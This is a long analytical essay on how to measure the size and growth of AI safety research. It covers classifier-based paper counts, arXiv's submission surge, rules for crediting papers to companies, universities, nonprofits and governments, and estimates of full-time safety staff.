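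The 13 percent false-positive rate cannot hold for AI research in general. If it did, the classifier would flag at least 13 percent of all AI articles, even if none were about safety. It flagged only 2 or 3 percent, so its false-positive rate on ordinary AI articles can't be above about 3 percent. The rates probably differ because the articles ETO's staff labelled were a safety-heavy mix. A paper on finding tumours in scans is easier to reject than one on recognising blurred road signs, and papers like the tumour one make up a much larger share of the full corpus than of the labelled articles.

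The precision measured on the test articles doesn't apply to a collection with a different share of safety articles either. In 1,000 articles with the test set's mix, 309 would be about safety. The classifier would find 247 of those and wrongly flag 91 others, for a precision of 73 percent. If only 20 of the 1,000 were about safety and the error rates stayed the same, it would find 16 and wrongly flag 128, and precision would fall to 11 percent.

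Safety papers are rarer in the real corpus than in the test set, which lowers precision, but the other papers are easier to reject, which raises it. The published scores don't show which effect is larger. If precision stayed at 73.1 percent, an observed share of 2 percent would mean a true share of about 1.8 percent, and the false-positive rate would be just over 0.5 percent.

It is better to measure precision directly by hand-labelling a random sample of the papers the classifier flagged. A sample of 400 papers gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The true share is then the observed share multiplied by precision and divided by recall.

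Recall takes more work to measure. In the example with 100,000 papers, the classifier misses about 380 safety papers among the 98,000 it did not flag, so someone who read 1,000 unflagged papers at random would expect to find about four. A more efficient approach is to read mostly papers that the classifier nearly flagged, plus a smaller random sample of the rest, and to weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size.

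Classifier errors can also distort estimates of growth. If the observed share rises from 1 to 2 percent and the false-positive rate is 0.5 percent throughout, the true share has tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 percent. In the conference count, a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent would mean about five of the nine safety papers from 2019 were misclassified, and growth since then would be about 60-fold instead of 25-fold. A comparison starting in 2023, when there were 101 safety papers, is much less sensitive to these errors. The share grew 5.5-fold as published, and about sixfold with the same correction.

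### Choosing the total

The gap between ETO's 2 percent and the conferences' 8.3 percent comes mainly from the years covered. ETO's figure is an average over 2018 to 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences. Across all conference papers from 2019 to 2023, safety's share is 0.9 percent, less than half of ETO's. ETO's latest edition covers 2019 to 2024 and puts the share at about 3 percent, compared with 1.9 percent at the conferences over the same years.

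The conference count's narrower definition is a likely reason for this. The choice of venue probably has the opposite effect. ETO calculates safety's share of all AI research, from medical imaging to robotics, and much of that is applied work with no safety component. The conferences mostly publish research on machine learning itself, where safety topics come up more often. Nobody has applied both definitions to the same papers, so the size of each effect is unknown.

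The safety share of AI research also differs widely between countries. Dividing ETO's safety figures by its figures for all AI articles gives about 4.5 percent for articles with an American author and 1.5 percent for those with a Chinese author. The world share can therefore fall because countries with a low share publish more AI research, even if safety research grows everywhere.

The total also has to include the papers being counted. ETO found more than 130,000 articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, so it had somewhat over 40 safety articles for every 100 on language models. Many of the safety articles concern other systems, such as image classifiers, so this ratio is not the share of language-model research that was about safety. To calculate that share, a researcher would have to count only the safety papers about language models.

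A total like ETO's is the right denominator for safety's share of the world's AI research. A conference total better shows how much attention safety gets from researchers who develop machine-learning methods. With either total, a figure such as "two percent of AI research" should come with the definition of safety research, the years covered and the total used.

### Work that the counts miss

Chinese is the second most common language in academic publishing, after English. ETO says its published figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract because Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language papers hard to obtain. Including the missing papers would raise the number of safety articles, but it might lower safety's share of AI research. The share would fall if Chinese-language AI research has the same low proportion of safety work as English-language articles by Chinese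 authors.

ETO warns that its data for the latest two years may also have material gaps, because sources take time to add publications. Safety research is growing faster than AI research as a whole, so a larger proportion of it falls in those years. The gaps therefore probably lower its measured share of AI research as well as its total.

The conference count has no such delay, but it leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts unless a main conference later accepted the same work. The researchers who made it acknowledge that these formats make up a large part of safety research. Workshops are small meetings, often attached to a conference, where people present early results. A new topic may spend a year or two in workshops before it reaches the main programme, so conference counts tend to pick up new topics late.

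Blog posts make AI safety research particularly hard to count. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments. They added that MIRI had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work.

Adding blog posts to a paper count creates problems. Many posts summarise a paper that is already in the count. Posts also range from a few paragraphs to the equivalent of a full paper, with no reviewers to set a minimum. Counting safety posts but not other AI posts also raises safety's share of the total. It is safer to report posts separately, after removing those that duplicate a paper, and to leave them out of the percentage.

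### The surge in preprints

Paper counts track research effort over time only if a paper takes roughly the same amount of work from one year to the next. That has become much less safe to assume. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling, from 9,869 in September 2016, took about eight years.

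AI tools are part of the reason, because they speed up some real research but also make it easy to produce papers with little in them. According to Gault (2026), arXiv has seen more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", where researchers slice one study into several articles. If one team publishes a safety study as a single paper and another slices a similar study into four, the second team's work counts four times as much.

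Submissions to arXiv as a whole doubled over the two years, but Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold. Gault gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, which is much less plausible. Computer science already made up more than a third of submissions in 2024, so sixfold growth there would by itself have more than doubled arXiv's total. Measured against the AI category, safety's share could fall sharply even while safety research kept growing.

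AI tools may inflate the number of safety papers more than the number of other AI papers, which would raise safety's share of papers without any increase in its share of the work. A lot of safety research tests existing models, and a study that puts questions to existing chatbots is probably easier to automate than one that trains a new model.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out new practices and improves its moderation. Avasthi, who opposes the limit, points out that rejected papers count toward it too. Avasthi also argues that moderators' time, rather than the amount of science done, now determines how much research enters the record each month.

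The first month's figures suggest that arXiv's submission cap has not made arXiv counts useless as a measure of research output. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4 percent more than in September. The cap applies to submitters, so co-authors can probably take turns submitting, and most researchers write far fewer than 24 papers a year anyway. One month is too little to show whether people will hold papers back, combine them or post them elsewhere.

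The cap follows several other rule changes. In late 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for review articles and position papers in computer science, and The Decoder reports that authors now need proof of acceptance to submit them. In January 2026, according to Gault, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-written papers. The rule on reviews and position papers may affect safety research more than most fields, because safety researchers often use such papers to set out risks and propose research programmes.

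ETO's latest edition stops at 2024, so most of the surge and all of these rule changes will appear only in later editions. Researchers who extend a count past 2024 should mark each rule change on the trend line and check whether the count jumps there. They should also hand-label a new sample of recent papers, because a classifier tested on papers from 2023 may make different mistakes on papers written with help from AI tools.

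## Assigning papers to companies, universities, nonprofits and governments

Researchers can divide a set of safety papers among the four sectors by looking at where each paper's authors work. This is easy when all the authors share an employer. When they come from several sectors, the split depends on the rule for dividing credit.

### Four counting rules

Whole counting gives every organisation on a paper credit for one full paper. ETO counts this way, so an article with two authors from the University of Texas and one from the University of Tokyo counts as one article for each university. The totals for all organisations therefore add up to more than the number of papers.

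Fractional counting divides the credit for each paper according to each institution's share of its authors. A paper with two authors from Texas and one from Tokyo would count as two thirds of a paper for Texas and one third for Tokyo, so the totals add up to the number of papers.

The first-author rule assigns the whole paper to the first author's organisation, because in AI research the first author usually does most of the writing. The lead-organisation rule assigns it to whichever organisation seems to have led the work, which someone has to judge from the author list and acknowledgements.

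Suppose a doctoral student writes a paper during a fellowship at a safety nonprofit. The student is the first author and lists only a university as their affiliation. The other five authors are an employee of the nonprofit, a researcher at a government institute and three company researchers, one of whom mentored the student.

| Rule | Company | University | Nonprofit | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
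| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fractional counting | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| First author | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lead organisation, if the fellowship's host counts as the lead | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Depending on the rule, the company gets anything from no credit to a full paper. The lead-organisation rule could also give it the whole paper, if whoever applies the rule thinks the mentor was in charge. If the three company researchers worked for two different companies, giving each organisation full credit and then adding up the credits by sector would give the company sector two credits for one paper.

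Fractional counting is probably the best default for estimating how effort splits, because the credits add up to the number of papers. But it gives each author of a paper equal credit, so a mentor who gave an hour a week gets as much as a student who worked on the paper full time for six months.

The first-author rule tends to favour universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found 1,919 with both company and academic authors. Since about 2012, roughly 80 percent of these joint papers have had an academic first author. Companies would get credit for all the joint papers under whole counting but only about a fifth under the first-author rule. Yamauchi and Katsurai classify every organisation type except companies as "academic", including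 nonprofits and government bodies.

Some researchers give joint papers their own category. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, sorted papers into all-university, all-company and mixed teams. In its list of notable AI models, the research group Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from industry and at least 30 percent from academia, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). The invented paper would miss that threshold because only one author in six lists a university.

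### Five companies and six American universities

Strauss and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of companies and universities. They compared Anthropic, Google (including DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. They classified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety and reliability research. The journal version, published in 2026, has the same totals.

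| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole counts | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional counts | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional counts | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers, fractional counts | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

Fractional counting cut the universities' safety total by 45 percent and the companies' by 33 percent, so the companies' share rose. University researchers evidently coauthored more of their papers with people outside the eleven institutions. Those outsiders get about 41 percent of the credit for the 1,178 papers, and the five companies get about 22 percent. The 37 percent in the table is the companies' share of the remaining credit once the outsiders are removed.

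The whole counts for the two groups add up to 1,178, so any paper with authors in both groups was either counted twice in that total or assigned to only one group. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the groups, so there can't be many such papers. They also gave each author a single affiliation, choosing one of the eleven institutions if the author listed any of them. A University of Toronto professor with a second post at Google would therefore count only as a Google author.

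The study gives two sets of fractional totals for generative AI papers. One table lists 3,578 for universities and 1,527 for companies, while another, labelled "All Generative AI", lists 3,140 and 1,272. The differences, 438 and 255, exactly match the numbers of safety papers, so the smaller totals appear to exclude those papers. A reader who took the label literally would calculate that safety made up 14 percent of the universities' papers and 20 percent of the companies', rather than the roughly 12 and 17 percent that the larger totals give.

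Strauss and colleagues chose a sample of prominent institutions, so neither 33 nor 37 percent estimates companies' share of the world's safety research. All the universities in the sample are American, and it has no nonprofits or government bodies. Adding a seventh university would lower the companies' share, and adding Amazon or IBM would raise it. They also included research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but took university work from a database of papers. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, so Meta's total is probably too low.

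### Citations reverse the order

The companies wrote 30 percent of the generative AI papers and received 60 percent of the citations. Their papers averaged 78 citations, against 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues accounted for topic, in case the companies simply worked on more popular ones, and a company paper's odds of being among the 1 percent most cited were still about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

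Liang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older AI research. Among papers published in 2015, those by all-company teams were 74 percent more likely to be in the most-cited tenth than those by all-university teams. But university teams scored higher on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual the combinations of cited work were.

Citations are a poor measure of effort because they reflect how much attention a paper received, and papers about famous models receive a lot. Citation totals also depend heavily on a few papers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback had about 13,000 citations, but it seems to be missing from the data that Strauss and colleagues used. Adding it would raise OpenAI's citation total by nearly three quarters but the companies' combined share only from 60 to 63 percent, so the comparison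 between sectors is more robust than the ranking of individual companies.

### What companies and universities study

Company safety papers focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both topics grew quickly. Ethics and bias research came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues found little company work on policy or on how products behave in use, and hardly any on AI agents. The companies' share therefore depends on how safety research is defined, as well as on the counting rule. Their share would be higher under a narrow definition centred on alignment and lower under a broad one that includes bias.

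Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, counted fractionally. These make up 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The percentages are not shares of safety papers, and only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers counted as safety research.

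| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The search terms were narrow, so the true shares are probably higher for both groups. For example, the medical search used "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would miss an abstract that mentioned only patients and diagnoses.

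Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have commercial reasons to avoid publishing on the harms of their own products. That is plausible for misinformation, but the medical gap may have a simpler explanation: several of these universities run medical schools and hospitals. Companies also wrote nearly half of the papers on accuracy, even though false answers are among the best-known faults of their products.

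The number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues link this to reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Some of the fall may be due to delays in adding new papers to OpenAlex, the free database of scholarly work that supplied most of their data.

### Leading a paper or appearing on it

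The conference count shows how much an organisation's total can depend on the rule for assigning papers. The researchers searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, then used a language model to check each match and name the organisation that led the work.

| Lead organisation | Papers led | Organisation listed by any author | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
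| MATS | 48 | Google DeepMind | 107 |
| Mila | 46 | OpenAI | 74 |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | Anthropic | 51 |

Google DeepMind led 42 papers but appeared on 107, so it led about two in five of the papers its staff worked on. Company researchers often mentor or co-author work that people elsewhere lead. A fellowship and a university-linked institute in Montreal rank highest under the lead-organisation rule, while the top three organisations under whole counting are all companies.

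The researchers applied the lead-organisation rule unevenly. A fellowship such as MATS counted as the host even if the paper mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. They deliberately made their classifier lenient about naming universities and nonprofits as leads, but not companies, so Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. Google DeepMind's third place may therefore be partly a result of the method.

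The researchers also counted how many of the safety papers at these conferences had any link to the organisations and funders on their list. In 2019, five of the nine papers did. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve did, or 16 percent. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 percent.

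This measures the dedicated safety community and doesn't divide papers by sector, because the list mixes companies, nonprofits and funders. Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, many of which may come from universities. The other 84 percent of the 2026 papers could come from universities or from companies not on the list. Still, the low percentage shows that a tally built from a list of well-known safety organisations would miss most of the safety papers at these conferences.

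### Company authors in the worldwide count

ETO's count is a better guide to the worldwide split because it covers every organisation its sources record. Universities and public research institutes dominate the count. The table shows the eight organisations that rank in the top ten for both safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and highly cited safety articles, which are those in the most-cited 10% for their year.

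| Organisation | Safety articles | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% |
| MIT | 452 | 86 | 19% |
| Stanford University | 445 | 93 | 21% |
| UC Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 21% |
| Google | 363 | 119 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 | 26% |

Google and Microsoft have the highest shares of highly cited articles, which fits the pattern Strauss and colleagues found. But their comparison omits Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which rank second and third by number of articles.

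ETO doesn't publish the share of safety articles with a company author, but its list of the ten most active companies gives a rough idea. IBM ranks third, after Google and Microsoft, with 241 articles, followed by Amazon with 194, Tencent with 162, Alibaba with 125, Meta with 124, Bosch with 93, Nvidia with 83 and Baidu with 76. The ten figures add up to 1,787, about 3 percent of the roughly 56,000 safety articles. The true share for these ten is slightly lower, because an article by authors at two of the companies counts twice.

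Companies outside the top ten have at most 76 articles each. For the share for all companies to reach 10 percent, at least 50 more companies would need to have as many articles as Baidu. A share between 3 and 10 percent is therefore more likely, at least among articles with recorded affiliations.

That is far below the one third that Strauss and colleagues found, mainly because the two sources cover different institutions. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies that publish a lot with six universities, while ETO compares companies with every university in the world. ETO's broad definition also includes a lot of work on explainability and bias, much of it on older or specialised systems that the leading AI companies have little reason to study.

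OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in ETO's top ten, so an estimate based on ETO's figures would give very little information about two of the companies people most often have in mind when they ask how much industry contributes to safety research.

In *What holds AI safety together?*, two doctoral students in social science found the opposite ranking. They hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 to represent what people in the field regard as its core literature. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had more papers in this collection than any other institution. The students started from landmark papers and expanded the list using reading lists, online forums and searches for prominent researchers, so well-known work was much more likely to be included.

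### Why the American share fell

Affiliation data can also distort trends. The share of safety articles with an American author has fallen steeply across ETO's three editions. The shares in the table come from ETO's first and second editions and its current country figures. The article numbers for the two older editions are calculated from rounded totals.

| Years | All safety articles | American share | American articles | Chinese share | Chinese articles |
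|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 12% | 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 12% | 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

One possible cause is ETO's new method of identifying authors' organisations. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that the change added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and 3 million organisation affiliations, and that corrections lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science as a source, losing about 7 percent of its publications, fairly evenly across regions.

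These changes explain at least one to three percentage points of the nine-point fall from 30 to 21 percent, and probably more. Without them, the American total would have risen above 13,500, because 2024, a much busier year, replaced 2018. That would be at least 22 to 24 percent of 56,000 to 60,000 articles, depending on how many the lost source had supplied.

The new method can't explain the earlier fall from 40 to 30 percent, because both editions came out before it. Missing data are a likelier cause. The total grew by about 15,000 articles between those editions, but the American count grew by only about 1,500 and the Chinese count by 1,800. The two leading countries probably wrote more of the additional research than that, but many of the newer articles probably had no recorded affiliation. ETO includes such articles in its overall total but can't assign them to a country, which lowers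 every country's share.

The current edition seems to have the same problem. The top ten countries' figures add up to only 57 percent of all articles, even though an article with authors in two countries counts twice. At least 26 more countries would each have to match Japan, which is tenth, to cover the remaining 43 percent, so a sizeable share of articles probably has no country attached. Such articles usually have no known organisation either, which means the company share of about 3 percent is probably too low as well.

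Some of the decline in the American share is real. American output grew 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, the slowest growth in the top ten, while Chinese output grew 365 percent. The ratio of American to Chinese articles, which is less sensitive to missing data than either country's share of the total, also fell from 3.3 to 2.5 to 1.7 across the three editions.

### Organisations that databases miss

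A missing affiliation can remove an organisation from a count. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, so they collected the company's work from its website and counted 62 generative AI papers after fractional adjustment.

Even when a database has an organisation's name, it may not list the sector. ETO takes sectors from the Research Organization Registry, a public list that gives research organisations an identifier and a type. An organisation without an identifier gets no sector, so any split by sector omits its papers. ETO also doesn't link parts of an organisation to the whole, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" can appear as separate organisations, although both would still count as companies.

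Small nonprofits and government institutes are probably the first to drop out of the count when a database misses papers. Many are only a few years old, and some have changed their names or sit inside a larger body. A paper from the UK's AI Security Institute might list the institute's current name, its earlier name (the AI Safety Institute) or its parent department. Google will still have hundreds of papers if a database misses a few dozen, but a nonprofit with only six could be left with none.

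Suppose universities wrote 60 percent of 1,000 papers, companies 25 percent, nonprofits 10 percent and governments 5 percent. If a database identified the sector of 95 percent of the university and company papers but only half of the rest, and the researcher dropped the papers of unknown sector, the combined share of nonprofits and governments would fall from 15 to 8.5 percent. The universities' share would rise to about 65 percent. Reporting papers of unknown sector on a separate line is safer, because readers can see how much those papers might change the split.

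Authors' choices about which affiliations to list cause errors that no registry can fix. A student on a safety fellowship may list only the university, as in the invented paper, so the fellowship's work counts as academic. One of the students behind *What holds AI safety together?* said in a discussion of the results that this might partly explain why universities looked so central in their network of co-authors. Fellowships such as MATS keep lists of the papers they contributed to, and checking a paper count against those lists would show how often this happens.

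Researchers can recover many missing affiliations from the papers themselves. Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted affiliations from the PDFs because the databases often lacked them. Software then matched 22,408 of the 25,581 different affiliation texts to the registry. Where the registry did not determine an organisation's type, they combined a keyword rule, a web search and a trained classifier, and checked the cases where the three disagreed.

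The keyword rule labelled names academic if they contained a word such as "School" or "Department" and labelled all others industry. A nonprofit could therefore count as academic if it was in the registry and as industry if it wasn't, so some checking by hand is necessary.

Four people checked 1,842 disputed institutions by hand, which took about 35 hours. The 200 papers in *What holds AI safety together?* came from 363 institutions. At the same speed, assigning these institutions to the four sectors by hand would take about seven hours.

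## Counting the people who work on AI safety

Researchers who count people instead of papers usually start by listing the organisations that work on AI safety. They estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each organisation devotes to safety, add up the estimates, and fit a growth curve to the yearly totals.

Stephen McAleese has counted the people working on AI safety twice. The 2022 count came to about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the figures at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical, or 1,100 in total.

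McAleese estimated each organisation's FTEs from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". The post does not define what counts as safety. Its technical list includes alignment, interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluation and AI security, so its scope is close to, but somewhat wider than, the narrow definition that Delaney and colleagues use.

The totals depend on the version. The corrected post gives 629 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, of which 604 were still active in 2025. Another version gives 645 and 620. It lists Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research events, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, while the corrected post lists it once, with 30. The non-technical total is 500 FTEs at 49 organisations in the corrected text, but 489 at 45 in the table. These differences are small, but anyone reusing the list should add up the rows,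 because the corrected technical table still has the old total of 645 at the bottom.

### The list by sector

McAleese sorts organisations by topic, so the table below regroups the 604 active technical FTEs and the 489 non-technical ones into the four sectors. A few assignments are debatable, mostly among small start-ups and research groups.

| Sector | How the technical total adds up | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
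|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20, Apollo Research 19, Constellation 18, FAR AI 15, Transluce 15, 25 others 106 | 254 (42%) | 316 (65%) |
| Companies | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, Goodfire 29, OpenAI 15, Conjecture 10, ten others 39 | 163 (27%) | 20 (4%) |
| Universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15, David Bau's group 12, four groups of 10, ten others 49 | 136 (23%) | 53 (11%) |
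| Governments | UK AI Security Institute 50, ARIA (a British research funder) 1 | 51 (8%) | 100 (20%) |

Nonprofits come out well ahead on the list, whereas universities dominate ETO's paper count. The difference is partly due to how the list was made. A nonprofit set up to work on AI safety usually says so on its website and is easy to find, but a professor with four students working on robustness may never use the term and is easier to miss.

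The nonprofits' lead also depends on counting training programmes as nonprofits. MATS, Apart Research, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and PIBBSS mostly train or host researchers, and they account for 83 of the nonprofits' 254 technical FTEs. If all 83 were counted under universities instead, universities would have 219 technical FTEs and nonprofits 171. Some of these people, but certainly not all, have university posts.

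The government figure for non-technical work includes 50 FTEs at the European Union's AI Office, 25 at the UK institute, 10 at its American counterpart and 15 at two state-backed Chinese bodies. Many of these people write or enforce rules. Across the whole non-technical list, McAleese labels organisations with only 161 FTEs as "research". Another 79 FTEs are at advocacy groups, and 223 are in the governance category, which mixes research centres and regulators. The often-quoted figure of 1,100 therefore covers people working on AI safety in a broad sense, and the number doing safety research is much lower.

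### Missing and overcounted staff

Readers of the post challenged many of the figures, usually for being too low. One was surprised at how few people McAleese had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that the figures cover only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and accepted that many other staff could sometimes work on safety.

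The list is also inconsistent across companies. It counts 10 non-technical FTEs each at OpenAI and DeepMind but none at Anthropic, which also employs people on policy. McAleese agreed to add more companies.

The list has similar gaps for university groups. A researcher at CHAI estimated that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on the list, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The only Chinese university group on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which rank second and third in ETO's count of safety articles, don't appear.

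Some of the non-technical figures are too high. The list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work there was relevant. McAleese explained that the figures for such centres are based on a guess about what fraction of the staff works on safety, and offered to lower this one. In 2022, after a similar exchange, McAleese had settled on about 4 FTEs for the same centre.

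Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years as well as the current one. If McAleese keeps finding people who had already been working on safety for years, there are probably more to find. The reader thought the true 2025 figure might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese gave two other reasons for the revisions. The new list covers more organisations, and it uses a different model of past staffing. The first reason amounts to the reader's point, since many of the added organisations already existed in 2022.

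### Why the growth rate is unreliable

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical totals from 2010 to 2025:

FTEs after *t* years = starting FTEs × (1 + growth rate)^*t*

The best-fitting growth rate was 21 percent a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 years. The number of organisations grew by 24 percent a year.

McAleese didn't have headcounts for each year, so the 2025 model uses each organisation's current staff numbers for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, more than half of that year's total of 50. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted only three or four there at the end of 2016. A reader who was in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing this work that year, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure of over 50 was too high.

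Inflating the early counts makes growth look slower. The new list gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022, while McAleese counted about 300 at the time. Growth from 386 to 604 over three years is 16 percent a year. Growth from 300 to 600 is 26 percent a year, but that is probably too high, because some of the increase comes from organisations that the 2022 count missed. The true rate is probably between the two.

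A list compiled in 2025 may also omit organisations that closed years ago and are hard to find now. Only three entries on the technical list have a closing date, all in 2024. One is MIRI, which reappears on the non-technical list as an advocacy group. Omitting closed organisations would make the early totals too low and growth appear too fast, though the backdated headcounts, which have the opposite effect, probably matter more in this list.

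The older model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew by the same number every year. That is more realistic for DeepMind than for an organisation that hires 20 people in its first year and then stops. The model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 20 percent below the count. A better method is to look up old versions of each team page in a web archive and record a separate figure for each year.

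Non-technical growth is even harder to interpret. McAleese found that a straight line fitted the data well and reported growth of about 30 percent a year. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage falls over time and 30 percent can only be an average. The two counts suggest a fivefold rise in three years, from 100 to about 500. But organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the table. Some must have hired, but others were missing from the first count or, like the Leverhulme Centre, were estimated much more generously in the second.

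As further evidence of growth, McAleese notes that 45 researchers had the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 had it in 2025. Researchers choose their own tags, so some of the rise may come from people relabelling work they were already doing.

The backdated headcounts are enough to make the 21 percent unreliable for comparison with growth in research on AI capabilities. One reader compared it with capabilities growth of perhaps 30 to 40 percent a year and concluded that safety was falling behind, which may still be true.

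### Newer figures for 2026

McAleese's list appears to be the latest count that covers the field organisation by organisation. Extending its curve by a year would give about 730 technical FTEs in 2026. A few organisations have newer headcounts, which show how quickly individual entries go out of date.

McAleese counted 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 of them technical. The institute itself says it has over 100 technical staff, and it also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees in total in May. The institute's figure and The Star's can't both be exact, and the institute is better placed to know how many technical staff it has.

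Using 100 for the institute would double the government sector's technical total to 101 and raise its share from 8 to 15 percent. This overstates the increase in share, because companies, universities and nonprofits have been hiring too. The headcounts for all sectors need to be from the same date for the shares to be accurate.

McAleese's figure for the EU's AI Office was 50. In 2026 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the non-technical label is doubtful. But the office also enforces the EU's AI Act, so much of the unit's work is probably checking companies' compliance, and an estimate of research effort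 should include only some of the unit's work.

The unit may have grown since. The European Commission (2026) advertised for contract staff, mainly for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with applications open until 8 September. The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six, so the headcount could also fall fairly quickly.

Training programmes are also expanding. MATS (2026) announced that it would move to three fellowships a year, starting with a ten-week one in autumn 2026. If all three were as large as the summer cohort of 120, they would take about 360 fellows a year. At ten to twelve weeks each, that would be roughly 70 to 90 FTEs, compared with the 20 that McAleese lists for MATS.

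Adding all of a fellowship programme's FTEs to the total would count some people twice. A fellow who is a doctoral student may already be counted in a university group, and most mentors have jobs at other organisations on the list. Counting each person only under their main employer would avoid this. The programme's figure would then include only its own staff and the fellows who have no other post.

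### Why other estimates run to thousands

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand people", several times McAleese's total, focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable mental work. It also cites the figure of 1,100, but considers this probably an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly say they work on AI safety.

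The 2025 count mainly misses academics. McAleese had already raised this problem in a 2024 forum reply, suspecting that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations. In the discussion of the 2025 count, McAleese accepted that it measures staff at safety organisations. It therefore leaves out professors who work entirely on safety but don't call it that, and people who think of themselves as language-model researchers and divide their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The conference count supports this, since it found no link to dedicated safety organisations or their funders in 84 percent of the 2026 safety papers it could search.

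The two estimates also cover different work. The risks 80,000 Hours considers include small groups using AI to seize power and the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the same "few thousand" people and adds that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. 80,000 Hours also counts people, while McAleese counts FTEs, so an academic who spends a third of the week on safety could add one to the 80,000 Hours total and a third to McAleese's.

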